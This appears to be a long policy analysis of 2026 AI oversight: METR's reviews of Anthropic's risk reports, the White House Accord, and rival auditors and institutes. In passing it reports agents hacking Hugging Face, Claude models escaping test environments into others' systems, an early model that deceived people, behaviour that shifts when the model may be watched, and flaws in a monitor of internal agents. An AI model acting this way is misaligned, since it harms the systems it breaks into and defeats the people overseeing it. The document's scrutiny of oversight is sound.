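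METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day earlier, on October 14. Anthropic's announcement emphasizes evaluators' access to information, while METR's approach addresses what is withheld from readers. METR asks for the right to disclose that a company has redacted material and to say whether any finding depended significantly on that material. These terms are compatible with Anthropic's and stop a company from hiding that it has made redactions, but they don't give METR any say over what counts as sensitive.

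### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic said there was a "very low" chance of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and judged that the evidence did not support the conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no." More fundamentally, the company had considered only whether AI could take over research completely, overlooking that an AI that made human researchers several times faster could also be dangerous.

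METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's review was careful, but its method would not work for a model that only Anthropic's employees can use, because the public would have nothing to report.

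METR issued two versions of its review. It recommended the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic had written it. The updated version took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it did not publish, but does not judge whether Anthropic should have published more.

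Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low." METR responded to this part of the report on October 20 with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

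That is a much weaker reassurance than Anthropic's rating suggests, because it will stop applying as the models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

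Jurkovic and his coauthors had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, because they began before the new access existed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed no conclusions after hearing its comments.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence redacted

On November 5 METR published a much deeper look inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is about how much AI is speeding up AI development. That speedup could leave less and less time to notice a dangerous model before its successor arrives.

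METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. Most of this work took place before the October 15 announcement, so the assessment isn't a clean test of the new arrangement.

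Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted separate trends to the scores from before and after October 2025 and found the later trend 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that the earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

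METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI. If the new rate is twice the old one, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

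METR could correct a public claim by Anthropic only because it had access to the private version of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

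In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This finding came from outside the company and sixteen weeks later, which limits its value as an early warning.

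Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His defense of them is reasonable, because anyone who wants AI development to slow down should hesitate to publish the methods that sped it up. But the same details are commercially valuable, so Anthropic would want to hide them even if it didn't care about the pace of AI, and Anthropic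 alone decided what to cut.

Anthropic's control over METR's text has varied between publications. For example, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit (METR, 2026).

| METR's publication | What companies could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit | No important redactions except where METR noted them |
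| Summary of Mythos 5.1 tests, September 1 | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Review of misalignment risk, October 20 | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| Assessment of AI research acceleration, November 5 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic made no changes to the review it could have vetoed, probably because the reviewers had seen little secret information. The acceleration team saw far more of it, so Anthropic had much more to cut. Better access can therefore make conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

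### The Hugging Face investigation

METR has had an easier time publishing evidence about events that have already happened. In July 2026 it set out how outside researchers could investigate cases in which AI agents act against human intentions. On August 26 it published an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR calls it "brief," but it included a methods appendix.

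On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and used it to discuss risks from AI agents across the industry. Legislators can grasp an incident more easily than an estimate of how fast a benchmark index is rising. An incident also put METR in a stronger position as an evaluator, because it could ask what the agents had done instead of judging a company's forecast of what they might do.

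### The dispute over independence

By then METR's independence had become an issue in Washington. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who founded METR's former parent, the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

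METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The timing helps METR's case on the August investigation, but not on its future work at OpenAI, which has since agreed to more assessments. METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

METR has followed that policy in public. In the acceleration assessment, it disclosed that one team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and had turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But readers can't tell from a disclosure whether the conflict affected the work.

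*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. Gyges starts from METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. People at AI companies answer that the field has always been small, and that those who have worked at a frontier lab are well suited to evaluating its models. That may be true, but the rules bar accountants from auditing their friends even when they know the friends' business well.

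Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. The $10 million is about a seventh of what METR raised in the six months to August, so METR could probably survive without it.

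Gyges also argues that free tokens are equivalent to cash, because tokens are what the companies sell. The tokens are certainly worth a lot, but METR would gain little independence by paying for them, because it would still need the company's permission to study an unreleased model.

The complaint about staffing is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic has thousands. The acceleration assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks. METR staff have previously argued that companies' reluctance to share information holds them back more than a shortage of people does. Now that two companies have started to share more, the shortage may matter more.

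Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges raises this last and treats it as the least important point, but it is arguably the most important. That power would put pressure even on an evaluator whose staff had no friends at the company and no donors in common with it. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who also work alongside the staff they watch, is flawed because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The comparison makes METR sound more powerful than it is, though Gyges goes well beyond the evidence in calling it a malicious lie.

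Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its harshest findings. An evaluator that existed only to make Anthropic look good probably would not have called the company's evidence "far from adequate" or said that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, October and November. The risk may have been low each time. METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous, so no one can know how either of them would behave if it did.

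### Showing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, has proposed a way for outsiders to judge evaluators without having to trust them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that enthusiasm for "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because an auditor needs definite claims to check and settled methods for checking them. Companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and a model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned to do well on those tests.

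She thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists: form hypotheses, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another. They mostly do this through public documents, because competitors face legal and social barriers to sharing details in private. Scientists outside the industry could also join the debate over safety standards. Their incentives would differ from the companies' because they stand to lose from a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster AI development.

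Her proposal also bears on the independence dispute. If METR publishes its evidence and methods, other researchers can see whether it did a good job, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they would not have to share its judgment on difficult questions. Cotra's example is the Hugging Face report. METR withheld its prompts and code, but she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

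The acceleration assessment, published six weeks later, fell well short of this standard. Readers can check the benchmark analysis, which allows for anything from a slight speedup to almost a tripling. But to accept METR's conclusion of "about twice," they have to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence. Cotra had acknowledged that companies' intellectual property would make perfect transparency impossible, but in this case Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. METR is therefore doing something close to the certification she had warned against, and its donors and its staff's friendships matter again.

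But her case against verification may be too strong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a design in which evaluators try to confirm or refute developers' specific safety claims. METR's own review in May is some evidence for this approach. Anthropic's claim of "very low" risk was vague, but METR could still show that a flawed survey did not support it.

### Whether METR has changed a company's decision

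Companies have most clearly acted on METR's findings by fixing problems. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in actual use, though METR has not verified this. In its May review, METR also expected Anthropic to revise its risk report along lines the two had evidently discussed.

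OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, a more demanding form of restraint. Cotra links these decisions to a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. METR investigated one of those incidents, and its findings may have strengthened the case for slowing down. But the companies knew about the incidents anyway, and there is no public evidence that METR's account was decisive.

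Letting evaluators in is also a form of restraint, since it exposes a company to an outside check. METR had been asking for better access for years, but pressure on the companies grew in the autumn of 2026 because of the incidents and their own leaders' calls for a slowdown. METR did little to create that pressure, but it was the kind of partner that companies look for when they are under it. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, which it presented as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

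METR's terms with OpenAI show how little it can insist on. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Instead, METR will assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date. METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI allows. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but points out that it isn't what Altman promised.

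Anthropic has set limits too. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Of the planned checks, this was the most relevant to restraint, because computing power is scarce and a company that uses more of it for safety has less for its next model. METR could only report that Anthropic had dropped the check.

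The terms Anthropic has announced do not oblige it to act on METR's findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating serious findings. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. No company is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because METR told it to.

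### Verdict

METR has as much credibility with companies as a moderate intermediary could hope for. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Companies have continued to trust it with confidential information even though attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

METR's standing with governments varies by government. Britain funds it, the European AI Office pays for its help, and a US Senate inquiry has heard from METR's president. But Curi reports that some White House officials consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, and some METR staff have been targets of the campaign against effective altruism. METR could drop some donors, but addressing the complaint about closeness would be much harder without giving up the access that makes it useful.

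METR differs greatly from pause activists in both demands and tactics. It publishes measurements and doesn't campaign for a halt. Its critics point to overlaps in people and money, mostly with Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, and the critics cited here don't show any link to PauseAI or Stop AI.

METR can get companies to fix flaws and can embarrass them into describing their risks more accurately, but it has not shown that it can get them to hold anything back. There is also no sign that it could persuade activists to ease off. Its findings may well encourage them, because evidence that Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as before is a better argument for a halt than most of what PauseAI could produce on its own.

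## The White House Accord and the rival auditors

Each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has promised to bring in an outside auditor. A company could choose METR, or it could choose a consulting firm or defense contractor that has never had ties to the AI safety movement. Officials who distrust METR's connections may find such a firm easier to accept, though they might learn less from it.

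### What the companies promised

Trump and six executives signed the Accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four things that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into other systems
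2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

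The Accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding." AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. Barbry thought the audit was the strongest measure in the document, which runs to under 400 words, but that it would not stop models from hacking other systems. He also thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over.

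No safety group appears to have negotiated any of the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before and later circulated a draft among the other executives. Moderate safety groups had often asked for outside checks, and on September 12 Dario Amodei had proposed a demanding version, with evaluators working inside the companies and free to publish. The companies then agreed to a much looser version with a president who didn't want to regulate them. They were under pressure from hacking incidents and their own leaders' warnings, but they decided for themselves how much to concede. A moderate intermediary could still do the auditing, which is a smaller role.

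It also has to audit under the administration's scrutiny. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise. In October he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, and Clayton now chairs a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had blamed the push for AI safety on a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The task force has no stated power to approve or reject auditors, but its members' views could influence which auditor a company chooses.

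### Hired before there is much to audit

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31. It is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

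So a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audit has no completion date. A company could therefore meet every deadline with an auditor who had signed a contract but examined nothing. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the results.

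The companies can also hire almost any auditor they choose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but she is right that the Accord leaves these points undefined.

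The Accord and the December statement seem to describe different jobs for the auditor. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. In December the White House spoke of hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety." An experienced accountant could find out whether staff followed a testing procedure, but judging whether the model is safe takes people who can test it themselves and know how tests go wrong.

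Two of the six companies have named evaluators. Anthropic's October announcement mentioned the Accord and listed METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. OpenAI signed with METR and three other evaluators in November. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named any. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two companies best known for hiring evaluators, and METR's troubles in Washington have evidently not stopped them from hiring it, so its rivals' best chance may be with the other four.

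### Accenture, Booz Allen and Schellman

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on September 18, four days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax. It chose Accenture, a global consulting company that works for businesses and governments. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

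Part of Accenture's appeal may be that it would be very hard to portray as a front for effective altruism. Anthropic gave a different reason, that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That knowledge should help it find out how a customer's AI agent might go wrong, but is less obviously useful for finding out whether a model is hiding what it can do.

Accenture can hire people who know more about that, but there aren't many of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise no one can audit that role. Accenture would have to compete with its clients to hire these experts.

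Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude and a dedicated business group would help sell it to large companies. Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

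Accenture might still count as independent by Anthropic's standard, because its annual revenue is around $70 billion and it could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. But it has thousands of consultants whose work depends on customers' trust in Claude. If its evaluators found something alarming, publishing the finding would hurt Accenture's sales.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a defense and technology contractor, earns nearly all its revenue from the US government and already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and leave out important things, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses vary.

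Syphard's criticism is fair for many benchmarks, some of which grew out of companies' efforts to market their models. A model can score highly for writing working programs that are full of security holes. But the criticism doesn't fit METR well. METR's review of sabotage risk and its investigation of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face were not performance tests. Syphard's examples are about reliability and security, which a government buyer would care about, but they don't cover whether a model would deceive the people testing it.

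Officials might like Booz Allen because they already trust it with classified work. It would have little reason to flatter OpenAI, but a strong reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the administration, such as that a model the Pentagon wanted to use was unsafe. Companies may also have doubts. Anthropic, for example, has been in court against the Pentagon and might hesitate to give a Pentagon contractor free access to its offices.

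Schellman comes from the older business of checking companies' security and privacy controls against published standards. It is accredited, which means another body checks its competence and impartiality. In January 2025 it certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI.

That certificate covers management, and an audit of this type can reveal little about a model. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Schellman was not at fault, because the standard does not require anyone to test what a model will do. But an audit limited to the same checks could miss the kind of incident that led to the Accord.

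Desai accepts that her profession can't do the whole job. She says technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. As an example of combining their skills, she cites a new service that pairs a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. She also wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. METR already does much of the first two, but few AI evaluators have anything like an independent quality review.

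### What happens when the client pays

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that was also paid by a company it audited. Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Accenture had broken away by the time of the scandal and had no part in it.

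Client-paid auditing can fail even if, as its defenders usually argue, an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client's fee. Andersen's reputation was certainly worth more than Enron's $52 million fee, but the partners in charge of the account stood to lose their largest client if they objected, and the whole firm suffered because they did not.

Bond ratings, which are also professional opinions that someone has to pay for, offer better evidence of how common this is than one scandal does. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two main rating agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's was already charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. While investors were paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's did to the same bonds. After it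 began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those that would bring in higher fees.

The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

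The Gujarat reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Rechecking their work may have mattered just as much, and it would be harder to copy in AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is under control, so an auditor who wanted to please the client could defend a generous judgment as reasonable.

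The six companies could still adopt the rest of the package by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. The Accord already commits them to meet regularly to set standards, and they could agree on this at those meetings. Elon Musk joked that the executives were "grading each other's homework," and each company currently also chooses its own auditor.

Even if someone else paid the auditors, they could still grow too close to the staff of the company they audit. Chiodo worries about auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, because they would then have to criticize people who were almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The concern applies as much to METR's team at Anthropic as to Accenture's. But Chiodo also thinks that auditors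 need access to people above all, and can do very little with a million documents and no one to ask about them. It is hard to see how auditors could get that access without the risk of becoming too friendly with the staff.

Evaluators inside a company may also see an unusually well-behaved model. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that frontier models change their behavior depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An evaluator working from an employee's account would have to allow for this, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the field doesn't yet know how.

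### SecureBio, Apollo Research and AVERI

Three smaller organizations have expertise that the large firms lack. SecureBio, a nonprofit, studies whether AI could help someone cause a pandemic. It helped create a test of the practical problems virologists run into in the laboratory. Solving those problems is much closer to what a weapon maker would need to do than answering textbook questions. The Accord names biosecurity as one of the risks, and officials who find talk of rogue AI far-fetched can still see biosecurity as a matter of national security.

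Apollo Research, based in London, tests AI models for scheming, which means pursuing their own aims while hiding them from people. It has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has shown that it will give a client bad news. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because the model deceived people so often. Anthropic made the advice public, then released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic might have fixed it anyway, so this doesn't prove that Apollo restrained the company, but METR has not publicly had to give such blunt advice.

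Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out what a good audit of a frontier company would involve. AVERI doesn't plan to conduct audits itself. It has proposed a scale of assurance levels, ranging from a limited review that relies heavily on the company's cooperation to checks rigorous enough to withstand an attempt to deceive the auditors. If the signers adopted something like this, a reader could at least tell which kind of audit a company had bought.

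These groups have ties to the safety movement. Open Philanthropy has given grants to both SecureBio and Apollo, and SecureBio built its virology test with the Center for AI Safety. The center's past link to Humans First, a group led by one of Trump's own supporters, was enough to make Trump's allies suspicious of that group. The same reasoning would cast suspicion on SecureBio. These organizations are less well known than METR, and critics have so far paid them less attention, but that may change if one of them publishes a finding that embarrasses a company or the White House.

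### The government institutes

Government testers avoid the problem of being paid by their clients, because taxpayers fund them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Accenture alone expects to invest twenty times the American center's annual budget.

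The British institute has been willing to publish unfavorable findings. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Anthropic said that year that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because of weaknesses found by the British and American institutes.

The institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Critics feared that it was giving up on broader harms. The change probably made the institute easier for American officials to accept, and it kept studying how people might lose control of AI. It doesn't seem to have lost much expertise by taking a less contentious name. But it has no legal power to make an American company hand over a model, and it belongs to a foreign government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The White House would be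 unlikely to let it become the main judge of whether American companies had kept a promise to the president.

The American center would be the natural choice for that. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it is a unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models before release. But in April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has had no permanent leader since. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and members of Congress were asking why.

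Meanwhile the White House was getting more involved. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials around April to help manage the center. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to those two. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

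In defense of the new arrangement, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and some people outside government think that being close to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. No one has shown that this has happened. The center stopped publishing after the White House became involved, but it was also losing staff and directors at the time, which could explain the stop just as well.

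Whatever the reason, outsiders can no longer check its work. At the December 3 meeting, officials and companies jointly repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat." That may well be true, but a testing center that published its evidence could have given people a reason to believe it beyond the word of the government and the companies.

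### Verdicts

Commercial firms are the most acceptable to officials and have the least to do with pause activists. They are also acceptable to companies, which can choose, pay and replace them. Accenture may become a capable evaluator if it spends its billion dollars well, but it has more reasons than METR to keep bad news quiet. Booz Allen would probably be tougher on companies than on the government. Neither firm has publicly made a frontier company hold anything back, and neither has any standing with activists who want a halt.

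Accredited assessors such as Schellman have the best rules on independence but know the least about how frontier models behave. Companies and officials are used to them. As long as someone else tests the models, these assessors could get a company to document its controls and correct lapses, which is a modest form of restraint.

SecureBio and Apollo have the expertise, and Apollo has shown that it will tell a company not to deploy a model. Companies trust both enough to let them test models. Their work is very different from pause activism, but their funding has come from similar sources, so their credibility in Washington could disappear as quickly as METR's did. AVERI could improve other people's audits, but it has none of its own that it could use to press a company.

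The UK institute is credible with AI companies, isn't funded by them, and has found flaws that they then fixed. It is the strongest of these bodies everywhere except in Washington. CAISSI has access to models and to the president, and with White House backing it could probably get more restraint from companies than any private auditor could. But it has stopped publishing, and it now answers to officials who want the industry to police itself, so its private approval of a model would give safety groups and voters little reason to ease their pressure on the company.

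## RAND, GovAI and other policy think tanks

Policy think tanks specialize in working out details that the White House Accord leaves open, such as what a company must do if its auditor finds something alarming. RAND helped the Biden White House write rules for frontier companies, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a plan for rival companies to jointly stop work when one of them builds a dangerous model.

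### Who pays RAND

RAND, a nonprofit, has done research for the US military since the 1940s. It runs four federally funded research centers, whose sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of War, the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security, according to RAND's *About NSRD*. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts its revenue for the 2025 financial year at $469.7 million. About 71 percent came from federal agencies and less than 1 percent from private companies. The commercial clients that commissioned at least $100,000 of work include Microsoft's Dutch arm but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

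RAND therefore risks less than METR does by annoying an AI company, because METR needs the companies' permission to do its work, but RAND would have more to lose if it annoyed a president.

Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. He had led White House policy on technology and national security under Biden, and before that was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (RAND, 2022). RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) lists preventing technological disaster among his first priorities.

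In October 2023, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He divided it among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a center for research on China and a fund for work on emerging technology, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy later gave another $6 million, which Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

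These gifts are small relative to RAND's total revenue, but they may matter a great deal to its work on AI, which is only one of many subjects it studies. Discretionary money also lets Matheny study questions that no federal agency has asked. That is valuable if the agencies are neglecting a risk, but critics would also expect a donor with a cause to fund such work. RAND's other supporters make it harder to portray as one movement's project. Its 2025 lists of supporters include Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, but also the Charles Koch Foundation and Joyce and Donald Rumsfeld.

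### The executive order of 2023

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government information about the models' training, the results of safety tests, and how the companies protected the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

That December, POLITICO reported that RAND had played a key part in writing the order. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and that Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, were well-known effective altruists who had worked together in the Biden White House.

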